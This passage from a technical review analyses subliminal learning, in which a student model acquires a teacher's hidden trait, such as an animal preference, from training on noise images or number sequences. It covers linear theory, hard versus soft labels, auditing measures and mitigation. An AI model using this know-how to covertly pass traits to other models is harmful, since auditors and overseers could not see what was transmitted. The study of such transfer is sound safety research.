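*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested how well the geometry predicts transfer in the digit experiment. Its measure, coverage, is the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher displacement. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's accuracy on digits. The quantity $D^{\top}FD$ from the one-step theorem and the fall in the carrier loss were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.10 and −0.13). For noise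 containing only fine detail, coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer.

The linear solution suggests why coverage works. The cosine is 1 when all of $D$ lies in directions with the same eigenvalue, because the student then recovers every part at the same rate. It is low when a few steep directions dominate the first step. With unlimited training, the student would recover all of $D$ except the part in directions with $\lambda=0$, so coverage is useful because real training runs stop. Even the successful fine-detail noise had a coverage of only 0.056, so a run can transfer a great deal even when its first step is almost perpendicular to the teacher displacement.

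Madl also found that the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the teacher moves further. The cosine between the student's actual first step and $FD$ fell from 0.98 when the teacher had moved only a short way to 0.87 when it had moved further.

### Recovering a known steering vector

In an ordinary language model, $F$ has billions of rows, and a prompted teacher has no displacement to recover. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, avoided both problems by using a steering vector as the trait. They trained a vector of 3,584 numbers on 50 questions and answers until it made a model favour an animal. They kept the vector's magnitude small so that the model would respond almost linearly.

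The steered model then wrote number sequences. The student was another copy of the same model with its original weights frozen, and training changed only an added vector that started at zero. The teacher's vector served as a known $D$, so its cosine with the student's vector measured recovery directly. Chen and colleagues did this for five animals in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

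Subliminal learning usually takes tens of thousands of examples. Small datasets might contain too little information about the trait, or the randomness of hard labels might obscure the information that is there. Training on soft labels for the same text distinguishes between these explanations because it removes the randomness without adding text.

At the start of training, the hard-label and soft-label gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when there was enough data, and both aligned poorly with the teacher's vector. The linear theory predicts this because both gradients estimate $FD$ instead of $D$. Chen and colleagues partly undid the effect of $F$ by multiplying the hard-label gradient by an approximate inverse of $F$, which improved alignment for all five animals. They chose the strength of this correction by comparing the result with the teacher's vector, so the correction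 tests the explanation but could not be used to recover an unknown trait.

Over a full training run, a student trained on soft labels recovered the teacher's vector almost completely from a few hundred sequences, while one trained on hard labels fell well short even with tens of thousands.

Chen and colleagues also checked the many-step formula in a run with soft labels for 500 sequences from Qwen. They estimated $F$, grouped its eigenvectors from steep to flat, and followed the student for 10,000 steps. Recovery spread from the steep groups to the flat ones, as the formula predicts. By the end, recovery was 0.99 in the steepest group and 0.77 in the flattest. The student's vector had a cosine of 0.969 with the predicted one. The main discrepancy was that flat directions recovered somewhat more slowly than predicted.

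### Why hard labels need so much data

If the $N$ sampled tokens are treated as independent, the random error in the hard-label gradient has covariance of about $F/N$. Along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the typical error is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$ and the signal is $\lambda\delta$, where $\delta$ is the teacher's component in that direction. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the signal shrinks faster than the error.

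Error in the flat directions hardly affects the first gradient, because everything in those directions is small. Recovering the teacher's component there means undoing the multiplication by $\lambda$, and this magnifies the error along with the signal. After $k$ steps, the expected squared error in the student's component is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,\delta^2+\frac{\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\right]^2}{N\lambda}$$

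The first term is what the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The second is magnified sampling noise, which approaches $1/(N\lambda)$. In the two-weight example with 100 sampled tokens, the trait after one step is −0.40, with a typical error of 0.05. In the limit of long training, the trait averages 1, but the typical error grows to 0.23, and nearly all of that error comes from the flat direction.

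Training should therefore have a best stopping point, which should come later with more data. With 500 hard-labelled sequences, Chen and colleagues' student came closest to the teacher's vector after 100 updates. Each time they doubled the number of sequences, the best stopping point moved later, to 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates. The soft-label student kept improving.

Training past the best point left the hard-label student further from the teacher than it started. After 1,000 updates on 500 sequences, its squared error was 2.756, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing scores 1. This doesn't contradict the one-step theorem, which concerns only the first step and, with sampled labels, only the average of that step.

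More passes over the same sequences can't remove the error because the sampled tokens stay the same, but sampling new completions can, even from the same prompts. Chen and colleagues found that drawing more completions from a fixed pool of 500 prompts worked as well as adding prompts.

The theory also predicts that traits lying mostly in flat directions are harder to recover. Gemma's students recovered less than Qwen's, and more of Gemma's teacher vectors lay in relatively flat directions. This fits the prediction, but a comparison of only two models is suggestive at best.

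*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary number-list experiments. More unique examples increased transfer, but repeating a small dataset for more epochs did not have the same effect. A large LoRA adapter trained on 10,000 examples barely acquired a preference for cats, but with a penalty on large weight changes, it acquired the preference at least about as strongly as a much smaller adapter did.

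Regularizing a student can help it copy a trait. In the linear model, a squared penalty of strength $\gamma$ on the weight change limits the recovered fraction to $\lambda/(\lambda+\gamma)$. This suppresses both signal and noise in the flat directions, so it helps if the noise there is the larger problem. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that regularization favours simpler solutions, and that these express the hidden preference more strongly. Repeating their experiment with soft labels would help to decide between the explanations. If the penalty works by suppressing sampling noise, most of its benefit should then disappear.

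Chen and colleagues' evidence that a few hundred sequences contain enough information is strong for steering vectors but much weaker for ordinary fine-tuning. Their student had only 3,584 adjustable numbers, and several hundred sequences contain thousands of tokens, where each token can reveal many directions. If a student trains millions or billions of weights, the same text could fail to reveal far more directions. Chen and colleagues did not test prompted teachers, LoRA students or full fine-tuning, and say their explanation may not extend to these cases.

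### Earlier theory of distillation

The projection result predates subliminal learning. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of it for linear classifiers that choose between two classes. The teacher has a weight vector $w_*$ with $d$ entries, and the student starts at zero and trains to convergence on the teacher's soft labels for $n$ inputs. With probability one, it ends at

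$$\hat w=\begin{cases}w_* & n\ge d\\ X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}w_* & n<d\end{cases}$$

The columns of $X$ are the training inputs. With at least $d$ inputs, the student recovers the teacher exactly. With fewer, it recovers the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the inputs, because every gradient is a weighted sum of those inputs and so training can't move the student's weights outside that span. Phuong and Lampert proved nearly the same result for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear step in between, provided the initial weights are small and suitably balanced.

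They also proved that an additional training example never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. They called this strong monotonicity and observed that it does not hold for training on hard labels. Strong monotonicity applies to the whole weight vector, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular trait. In the two-weight example, a student trained on nothing keeps a trait of 0, while one trained only on the steep direction ends at −0.5.

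*Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) extended the theory to very wide nonlinear networks. In such a network, each weight needs to move so little that the gradients of the outputs stay almost fixed during training. In this lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are those gradients. The paper showed that the student's final weight change is the projection of an "oracle" weight change onto the span of the gradients at the training inputs. The oracle is the change that would let the student reproduce its target on every input. For a student trained only on soft labels, the target is the teacher's output. If the teacher began at the same weights and also stayed in the lazy regime, its own displacement can serve as the oracle, which gives the endpoint $PD$ again.

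Ji and Zhu, like Phuong and Lampert, studied how often the student disagrees with the teacher on the task it is learning. Neither pair studied behaviour outside that task. Ji and Zhu showed that Phuong and Lampert's bound on the disagreement is too loose for wide networks, where it guarantees only that the probability is at most 1. Their own, tighter bound uses the actual angle between the student's weight change and the oracle's. They also found that mixing in hard labels made training less data-efficient. Their hard labels were the true classes, so this inefficiency came from the sudden jump between classes, not from the kind of sampling noise that Chen and colleagues studied.

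*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) later analysed what happens before training reaches the endpoint, using linear regression in which teacher and student train on the same inputs and both may stop early. After training for a time $T$, the teacher has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of its target in each direction, and the student recovers a similar fraction of what the teacher learned. So if the two have learned the same amount in a steep direction, the student has learned strictly less in a flat one. A trait that depends on flat directions should fade when models repeatedly distil from one another in this way.

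*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) compares training on a teacher's predictions with training on ordinary random labels, for students that see only some of the teacher's input features. If fresh examples keep arriving, both kinds of training lead to the same endpoint, but the student's weights vary less around it when it learns from predictions. For a student able to match its teacher exactly, the paper's formula gives a variance of zero with predictions and $1/(N\lambda)$ after $N$ random labels. The second value is the noise term that Chen and colleagues derived. Their hard-label students fell short because they reused a fixed sample.

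*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning (2026)* models a smaller student as further restricted to a subspace of the teacher's weights. Even with unlimited data, that student can represent only the part of the teacher that lies in the subspace.

### When transfer is full, partial, absent or reversed

Let $g_i$ be the trait gradient's component along the $i$-th eigenvector of $F$, and $\delta_i$ the teacher displacement's. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is what that direction contributes to the teacher's trait. With soft labels, the share of the trait that the student has acquired after $k$ steps is

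$$\frac{\sum_i\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^k\right]g_i\delta_i}{\sum_i g_i\delta_i}$$

After unlimited training, each bracket is 1 for a visible direction and 0 for an invisible one. The outcome then depends only on how the contributions divide between the two:

| Outcome after unlimited training | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full transfer | The invisible directions contribute nothing overall to the trait |
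| Partial transfer | The visible directions contribute part of the teacher's trait, and the invisible ones the rest |
| No transfer | The visible directions contribute nothing, or their contributions cancel |
| Reversed transfer | The visible directions together work against the trait |
| Exaggerated transfer | The invisible directions together work against the trait |

The student can fully acquire a trait without recovering all of the teacher's weights. In a shorter training run, very flat directions act almost like invisible ones. Hard labels add random error to every outcome, which can make it not worth training long enough to recover the flat directions.

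Partial transfer may also look like transfer of the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's log-probability of naming green more than that of naming emerald. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some competing answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. Preferences for related traits tended to rise together early in training and diverge later. Linear theory would predict this pattern if the part that related traits share were steep and the part that distinguishes them were flat, but confirming that would require measuring the eigenvalues.

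If the teacher took a single gradient step, reversal remains impossible for the objective it trained on. $D$ is then proportional to that objective's gradient, so each $g_i\delta_i$ is a positive multiple of $\delta_i^2$ and no direction's contribution can offset another's. The one-step guarantee therefore holds for any number of student steps, as long as $F$ and the trait gradient stay constant.

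## Does the one-step guarantee survive a full training run in small networks?

In a real network, the gradients of the outputs change as the weights move, so the guarantee may not hold after the student's first step. The teacher has also usually taken hundreds of steps before the student imitates it, so the teacher may be far from their shared starting point.

### How a step can lead away from the teacher

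Let $G$ be the gap between the teacher's weights and the student's after $k$ steps. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of the carrier outputs at the student's current weights, and $\bar J$ the average Jacobian along the straight line from student to teacher. The two models' outputs then differ by exactly $\bar J G$. With a squared-error loss on one input, the student's next step is $\eta J_k^{\top}\bar J G$, and its inner product with the gap is

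$$\eta\,(J_kG)\cdot(\bar JG)$$

If the Jacobian is the same everywhere, this is a squared length and can't be negative. If the Jacobian changes along the way, the two factors can point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and the carrier output $h(w)=2w-w^2$, and both models start at $w=0$. If training moves the teacher to 0.5, its output rises to 0.75, and the student's weight rises to match. If training moves the teacher to 3, its output falls to −3, so the student's weight falls. With small steps, the student settles at $w=-1$, where it imitates the teacher's output perfectly but its weight is 4 away from the teacher's, up from 3 before imitation.

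Zhang and Chen therefore treat the theorem as local. They argue that once the weights are far from their starting point, many different changes to them can reproduce the same carrier outputs, so a student can fit those outputs while its weights move in directions unrelated to the trait.

### Teachers that have moved far

Zhang and Chen varied how far the teacher moved by changing its learning rate. They used a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units and six auxiliary outputs, and the student trained on fresh noise in every epoch. As the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy on digits first rose, because the teacher was better at the task and its outputs differed more from the student's. The student's accuracy fell once the teacher had moved very far. Simulated quantum networks showed the same pattern.

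The changing Jacobian can explain the fall, but a simpler explanation may be that training was too short. The student always had about 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so training may end before a student with a distant teacher has moved far enough. Giving those students more steps would help separate the two explanations.

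The same work also settles a discrepancy in the experiment with swapped trousers and sandals. The plain network had passed on far more of the trait than its susceptibility $\chi$ predicted, but that estimate used only 16 digit images. Zhang and Chen repeated the calculation with all 5,000 images from the student's training:

| Network | $\chi$ from 16 images | $\chi$ from 5,000 images | Share of the trait transferred |
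|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, four hidden units | 0.11 | 0.45 | 41% |
| Quantum | 0.73 | 0.95 | 95% |

The new estimate for the plain network has a large uncertainty (±0.17), but the mismatch is no longer evidence that its training was nonlinear. Linear theory seems to work well here, even over a full training run.

Students learn less well from their teachers in very wide networks. Brockers and colleagues gave teacher and student identical starting weights and widened the last hidden layer to up to about 10,000 units. The teachers stayed accurate, while the students improved at first and then collapsed. The main cause was the student's auxiliary readout, which is trained with the rest of the network. Over $N$ noise images, the useful part of its gradient grows like $N$ and the random part like $\sqrt{dN}$, where $d$ is the layer's width. In a wide enough layer, the random part turns the readout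 away from the teacher's. Freezing the readout made the decline much slower but did not eliminate it.

This is compatible with the idea that wide networks train almost linearly, because that result depends on scaling the weights and the learning rate suitably with width. In the networks that Brockers and colleagues trained, the readouts moved more, relative to their starting size, as width increased.

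### One hundred runs of the digit classifier

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts. In each of 100 runs, the student took roughly 300 steps. At each step, they compared the imitation gradient on the current batch of noise with the gradient of the classification loss on 10,000 digits that the teacher had not trained on.

The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. On the rest, imitation pushed the student to classify digits slightly worse. The guarantee therefore does not hold for every step, although some of the negative values may be sampling error, since each imitation gradient came from a single batch. On average, imitation still pushed the student slightly toward better classification. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the classification loss also fell fastest.

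Kitkana and Arora's removal experiment, described earlier, tests whether this tendency causes the transfer. Let $g$ be the imitation gradient and $t$ the gradient of the classification loss. Whenever $g\cdot t$ was positive, they replaced $g$ with

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

Accuracy fell to chance, but imitation was barely affected. To first order, the removal multiplies the step's progress on imitation by one minus the squared cosine. At the average cosine of 0.0075, the student loses about 0.006% of that progress, which is too little to notice in the imitation loss.

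This is strong evidence that first-order effects drive the transfer, but the intervention removes the helpful component from steps that would improve classification and leaves the harmful steps alone. The harmful steps can then accumulate, which probably explains why the classification loss rose markedly during these runs. They could also hide a modest contribution from curvature. Removing the component from every step, whether it helps or harms classification, would be a cleaner test.

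Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which penalizes early drift from the base model, measured as the KL divergence between the student's current and initial auxiliary probabilities. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first of five epochs and then reduced it steadily to zero. It weakened the early alignment, but the students still reached 49.0% accuracy, compared with 55.3% without the penalty. The classification loss fell slowly at first and then faster as the penalty faded.

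Linear theory predicts roughly this. Since the penalty acts on the same outputs as the imitation loss, at equal strength it moves the student's target about halfway back toward the start in every visible direction. This slows learning of both the trait and the carrier task, and once the penalty is gone, the target returns to where it was. Language models may respond differently. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that liminal training substantially reduced trait transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

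### The product form

Li and colleagues try to explain why such weak alignment should persist. They start with a case in which the teacher takes one step on a digit image $x_o$ and the student takes one step on a noise image $x_u$. Let $M$ be the cross-kernel between the class logits on $x_o$ and the auxiliary logits on $x_u$. The student's class logits then change by

$$\Delta z(x_o)\approx-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^{\top}\nabla_z L_T,\qquad M=W_z\,K_g\,W_h^{\top}$$

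where $K_g=J_g(x_o)J_g(x_u)^{\top}$ measures how far the two images depend on the same shared weights. The product $MM^{\top}$ is the reason, given earlier, why such a step can't raise the teacher's loss to first order.

Over 1,500 training steps, a student's class logits kept moving in the direction that reduces the classification loss, though the movement was noisy from step to step. When the teacher had been trained from different starting weights than the student's, the movement stayed near zero, and a student trained this way reached only 9.52% accuracy.

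Transfer can occur even when the teacher and student start from different weights. Brockers and colleagues still found it in small networks after re-initializing the student's hidden layers, provided that the student's readout matched the teacher's, and Tang and colleagues found it between language models. Li and colleagues' conclusion that a shared start is a strict prerequisite is therefore too strong, even for small networks.

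### The number of imitated outputs

The auxiliary readout enters the product form as $W_h^{\top}W_h$, a square matrix whose rank is at most the number of auxiliary outputs. Directions of the internal representation that this matrix maps to zero have no effect on the auxiliary outputs, so the student can't learn about them from a single noise image. With very many random outputs, the matrix approaches a multiple of the identity and no longer filters out any direction.

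The rise in accuracy from one output to about five or ten fits this limit. The limit does not explain the plateau that follows, because ten outputs still depend on at most ten of the network's 100 dimensions. Li and colleagues, who used this network, suggest that the features needed to recognize digits occupy few dimensions. The number of classes may also matter, because ten logits have only nine independent differences, and nine auxiliary outputs are enough in principle for one noise image to affect all of them.

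Even with 100 outputs, the students stopped at about 83%, while the teacher scored about 96%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to changes in the Jacobian and interference between images. Training lasted only five epochs, so slow learning in flat directions could also contribute.

A whole training set can exceed the limit for one image. Brockers and colleagues reached about 83% accuracy with a single auxiliary output by training on a very large number of noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per epoch, adding auxiliary outputs never raised accuracy above about 29%.

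The reason is probably that the hidden units switch on and off. In a linear layer, the error on one auxiliary output would change the units' incoming weights in the same proportions whatever the image. The classifier uses ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and then receive no gradient. Each noise image activates a different set of units and so changes a different set of weights. These sets overlap a good deal. That may be why the forum user zroe1, in notes described as speculative, found about as many new strong directions in a student's last hidden layer as there were auxiliary outputs. The number of auxiliary outputs therefore seems to limit how quickly a student learns about the teacher more than what it can eventually learn.

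### Why noise works so well

The product form has no effect if $K_g$ is zero. Li and colleagues use this to explain why noise transfers more than real digits. They argue that noise activates more of the network's features, so it should overlap better with the test images.

Overlap with the test images does not seem to be all that matters, because other digits should then be the best inputs. It probably matters more how many directions of the teacher displacement the whole training set reveals. Even this does not explain why digits with shuffled pixels, which have less structure than real digits, transferred less.

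The best kind of noise also depends on the network. For convolutional students, Brockers and colleagues used noise with similar values in neighbouring pixels, because independent pixels did not reliably activate the convolutional features. So a carrier input works well when it activates the student's features broadly, and it does not have to consist of random pixels.

### What remains when the symmetry breaks

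The product form needs the same matrix $M$ in the student's step and the teacher's. After many steps, the teacher's matrix comes from other images and other weights. Li and colleagues therefore divide the effect of a later student step on the image $x_o$ into three contributions:

- The teacher's steps on $x_o$ itself, which keep the form $MM^{\top}$.
- A correction for changes in the Jacobian between those steps and the student's.
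- The teacher's steps on all other images.

They argue that the correction and the other images act like random noise that averages to zero, while the contribution from $x_o$ keeps adding up. This would explain why transfer is strong even though the alignment is weak at each step.

However, the reported accuracy is on test images, which the teacher never trained on, so the contribution that is supposed to add up is exactly zero for each of them. All of the transfer must come from the teacher's steps on other images, whose contributions therefore can't average to zero. Presumably the teacher's steps on many fours also help it recognize a new four, and the student inherits some of that. This is ordinary generalization, which the product form does not guarantee.

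The calculation also omits the student's movement since the start of training. As the student catches up, the gap between it and the teacher shrinks, and the push toward the teacher should shrink too. Kitkana and Arora found stronger alignment early in training, which is consistent with this.

The experiments therefore support sustained alignment better than the theory does. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for language models, with a similar gap. They split the student's total movement along a trait direction into an accumulated signal $S_T$ and a remainder $N_T$. The movement is positive if $S_T>|N_T|$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remainder is small.

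### From separate outputs to one vocabulary

A language model has no separate auxiliary outputs, so Li and colleagues treat its whole vocabulary as the auxiliary readout. Since a vocabulary has far more tokens than the internal representation has dimensions, they conclude that the limit on rank disappears and the readout passes everything on.

This leaves out the softmax, under which a token with almost no probability has almost no influence on the imitation loss. When a model continues a list of numbers, nearly all the probability is on digits and separators. For a model such as Qwen, which writes numbers one digit at a time, perhaps a dozen outputs matter at each position. The limit probably still matters little in practice, because every position in the text is a new input.

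Li and colleagues' own test on Qwen2.5-7B supports this explanation. They trained students to match a cat-loving teacher's final internal state on a random selection of its 3,584 coordinates. Students trained on one coordinate named the cat in about 6% of answers, compared with about 3% for an untrained model. The rate rose to between 50% and 63% with two to five coordinates, and to about 88% with 500, close to the teacher's 90.1%. But exact internal values contain far more information than sampled numbers, so these rates don't show how much a student can learn from text.

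Brockers and colleagues suggest a closer analogy, in which number tokens correspond to the auxiliary readout and animal names to the class readout. They expect the conditions for transfer to be stricter in language models, because the two readouts are only approximately separate. Training on numbers also directly affects the animal logits, since the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one, whereas the classifier's imitation loss does not depend on the class logits.

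The classifier is also a favourable case because its "trait" is the teacher's own training task. Unlike the classifier, most language-model students learn through small adapters. According to *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, training all the weights of a language model can also transfer a trait, but it takes much more varied data. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not produce the effect in language models.

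The classifier therefore shows that very small aligned steps can build a large ability through meaningless outputs, but its accuracies and thresholds should not be applied to language models. The closest evidence that steps accumulate similarly in language models comes from Liu and colleagues. They sorted number lists by how strongly the teacher's prompt favoured them, divided them into ten groups, and trained one student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average preference gap and the student's movement along the trait direction was 0.77 to 0.85, compared with at most 0.27 for single examples and single steps. Some of the increase comes from averaging, which hides the variation between individual lists.

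## What changes when training alters the network's features?

The linear solution for a student's final weights holds only while the gradients of its outputs stay fixed. If training changes those gradients, a carrier task can move a trait much more or much less than a calculation at the starting weights predicts.

### The lazy regime

The theory of fixed gradients comes from the study of very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described a network $f$ by the inner products of its output gradients at pairs of inputs:

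$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

Jacot and colleagues named this the neural tangent kernel. For a network with several outputs, the kernel has an entry for every pair of outputs, and the cross-kernel between carrier and trait outputs is one block of it. They proved that as the hidden layers of a randomly initialized network become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training.

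Training is lazy if the first-order formula predicts how the outputs change and the gradients stay close to their starting values. In feature learning, the gradients change substantially, usually because the internal representation does. The lower layers of a lazy network still learn, because the changes in its hidden units are large enough together, although each unit changes by a vanishing amount. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can even define features that evolve during lazy training.

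In the infinite-width limit, the kernel between two different outputs is zero. In the digit experiment, training the teacher's class outputs would therefore leave its auxiliary outputs unchanged, and training the student's auxiliary outputs would leave its class outputs unchanged. For a fixed set of images, subliminal learning should disappear as the network gets wider. This may explain part of the decline that Brockers and colleagues found in very wide networks, although they traced most of it to drift in the student's readout. The limit assumes independent random readouts, which a pretrained language model doesn't have, so the kernel between its different outputs need not be zero.

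Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that laziness depends on scale more than on width. For a single output $y$ with starting value $y_0$ and target $y^*$, their criterion is

$$\kappa=|y^*-y_0|\,\frac{\lVert\nabla^2y\rVert}{\lVert\nabla y\rVert^2}\ll 1$$

The second derivative $\nabla^2y$ measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, so $\kappa$ is small if the output can reach its target before its gradient has changed much. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary. Multiplying the output by a large factor makes a network of any width lazy, provided the scaled output starts near zero. Wide networks are not always lazy. If the output is a sum over $m$ hidden units, dividing the sum by $\sqrt m$ makes training lazy as $m$ grows, but dividing it by $m$ does not.

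The size of the starting weights has a similar effect. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that large starting weights lead to lazy training and small ones lead to feature learning, which they call the rich regime. Lazy training may be easier to analyze, but Chizat and colleagues found that forcing ordinary image networks into it made them less accurate.

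### A network with one shared weight

A network with three weights can show the difference. Let its carrier output be $y=aw$ and its trait output be $t=bw$. This is a simplified version of the digit classifier, where $w$ stands for the shared layers, $a$ for the auxiliary readout and $b$ for the class readout. Training uses only the squared error on $y$, so $b$ never changes.

If all three weights start at the same value $s$, the gradient of $y$ has entries $s$ for $a$ and $s$ for $w$. Its squared length is $2s^2$, and its inner product with the gradient of $t$ is $s^2$. Linear theory therefore predicts that the trait will change by half as much as the carrier output. The actual exchange rate at any point in training is

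$$\frac{dt}{dy}=\frac{ab}{a^2+w^2}=\frac{b}{2w}$$

The last step relies on $a$ and $w$ staying equal under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The rate starts at one half, then falls as $w$ grows.

| | Start at 0.1, target 1 | Start at 10, target 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion $\kappa$ | 49.5 | 0.005 |
| Trait change predicted by linear theory | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| Trait change under gradient flow | 0.09 | 0.50 |
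| Exchange rate at the end | 0.05 | 0.4975 |

From the small start, $a$ and $w$ both grow from 0.1 to 1. A larger $a$ makes $y$ more sensitive to $w$, so each further rise in $y$ needs a smaller rise in $w$. The trait is still computed from $w$ using the old value $b=0.1$, so it gains less with each equal rise in $y$. From the large start, the weights grow only from 10 to about 10.05, so the trait's gain per unit rise in $y$ hardly changes.

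Large initial weights do not guarantee lazy training if the target is far away. When the weights start at 10 and the target is 1,000, $\kappa$ is 4.5, and the trait rises by 216 instead of the predicted 450.

### Measuring the departure from linearity

The most direct measurement is the change in each kernel entry over training, divided by its starting value. In the small-start example, the carrier output's kernel with itself rises from 0.02 to 2, a relative change of 99, while the cross-kernel rises from 0.01 to 0.1, a relative change of 9. If both had grown by the same factor, training would only have gone faster, and the trait would have ended where linear theory predicted. A large kernel change on the carrier task therefore suggests that the trait prediction may be off, but does not show by how much.

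Another method puts the weight change from ordinary training into the first-order formula. In the example, the formula gives 0.19 for the carrier output at the final weights, when the actual value is 1, but it gives the trait output exactly, because $t$ is linear in $w$ while $b$ stays fixed. An experimenter who checked only the trait would find perfect linearity, even though linear theory had predicted more than five times the actual trait change. That prediction was too high because a linear network would have changed its weights differently. A stricter test trains a linearized copy of the network separately and compares the two after training.

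### Predictions that separate the regimes

With a squared-error loss, linear training makes the student's trait change proportional to the teacher's shift on the carrier inputs, so equal increases in the shift should change the trait by equal amounts. In the small-start example, however, raising $y$ from 0.01 to 0.505 adds 0.061 to the trait, while raising it by the same amount again adds only 0.029.

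Linear theory also predicts that the effects of two datasets add up, in either order, if their starting gradients are orthogonal. Suppose a second dataset trains $b$ directly from 0.1 to 1. Alone, it and the carrier task each add 0.09 to the trait. Together they add 0.99 instead of the predicted 0.18, because the trait is the product of the two weights they change.

Datasets with overlapping gradients are a poor test of feature learning because they interfere even in a linear network. Training on the second dataset overwrites some of what the network learned from the first, so order matters there too. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, experiments with several traits at once suggest that opposed traits can make transfer more specific to each trait. Feature learning could cause this interaction, but so could overlapping gradients.

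If training is lazy, gradients at the start should predict the final trait. Feature learning can change the trait even when those gradients predict no change. Suppose the shared-weight network starts with $a=0$ and $b=w=1$. Changing $w$ then does not affect the carrier output $y$, so the cross-kernel is zero. But as training raises $a$, $y$ begins to depend on $w$, and by the time $y$ reaches 1 the trait has risen by 0.27. Training to a target of −1 raises the trait by the same amount.

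In the digit experiment, gradients at the start of training predict transfer well. Madl mixed two kinds of noise image in varying proportions, keeping their overall strength constant, and measured coverage, the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher displacement. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, the student's accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. The relationship was weaker in a small transformer, where the rank correlation between coverage and transfer was 0.45.

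Coverage worked poorly in pretrained language models. It predicted a preference for a single word no better than chance in a Qwen model, and it was only weakly informative about sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false statements. Neither failure shows that the features changed. Coverage compares the student's step with the teacher's whole displacement instead of the trait's own gradient, and Madl attributes the failure on word preferences to the way related words share output weights.

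Long and Paulo's masking experiment comes closer to a test. Influences calculated at the starting weights were much less useful than those calculated from a trained copy of the model, as one would expect if the gradients had changed. But a number's influence also depends on the probability the model assigns to it, which changes even in lazy training. One could separate changes in the gradients from changes in the probabilities by calculating influences from the trained copy's probabilities and the logit gradients at the starting weights. If these influences worked as well as the trained copy's own, feature learning would not be needed to explain the result.

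### Which regime does language-model fine-tuning occupy?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made the first systematic attempt to test whether fine-tuning is lazy, meaning that it barely changes the network's features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted a run as lazy if a classifier built only from the starting kernel reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the first-order formula recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel entries changed by less than twice their size on average.

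Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met these conditions. This supports linear theory less strongly than it may seem to, because a kernel would still have counted as fixed if its entries had doubled. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements.

The wording of the task mattered a great deal. Lazy training was more common when a prompt turned the task into filling in a blank, much as in pretraining. One reason, according to the paper's theorem, is that a sufficiently wide pretrained model needs only a small, lazy adjustment if it can already almost solve the task. The learning rate mattered too. On a news-classification task, the starting kernel could solve the problem, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy took the model out of the lazy regime.

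They also proved that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is lazy, LoRA of sufficiently high rank follows almost the same kernel. One of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero and the other at random. At first only the zero matrix receives a gradient, which is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so the kernel stays almost the same. But as the zero matrix grows, the random one starts to change too, just as $w$ did once $a$ was no longer zero.

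*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives learning rates at which LoRA changes a model's features by an amount that doesn't shrink as the model gets wider. A model trained with LoRA at these rates should keep learning features at any width, so LoRA training is not inherently lazy.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied the stricter test to rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base, comparing the fine-tuned model with a separately trained linearized one. They also added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

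| Task | KL divergence without penalty | With the strongest penalty | Accuracy without penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 0.21 | 0.11 | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.54 | 0.32 | 91.6% | 89.3% |

Even a gap of 0.32 is considerable when there are only two possible answers. The penalty generally brought the models closer, but on sentiment, a weak penalty gave a slightly larger gap than no penalty.

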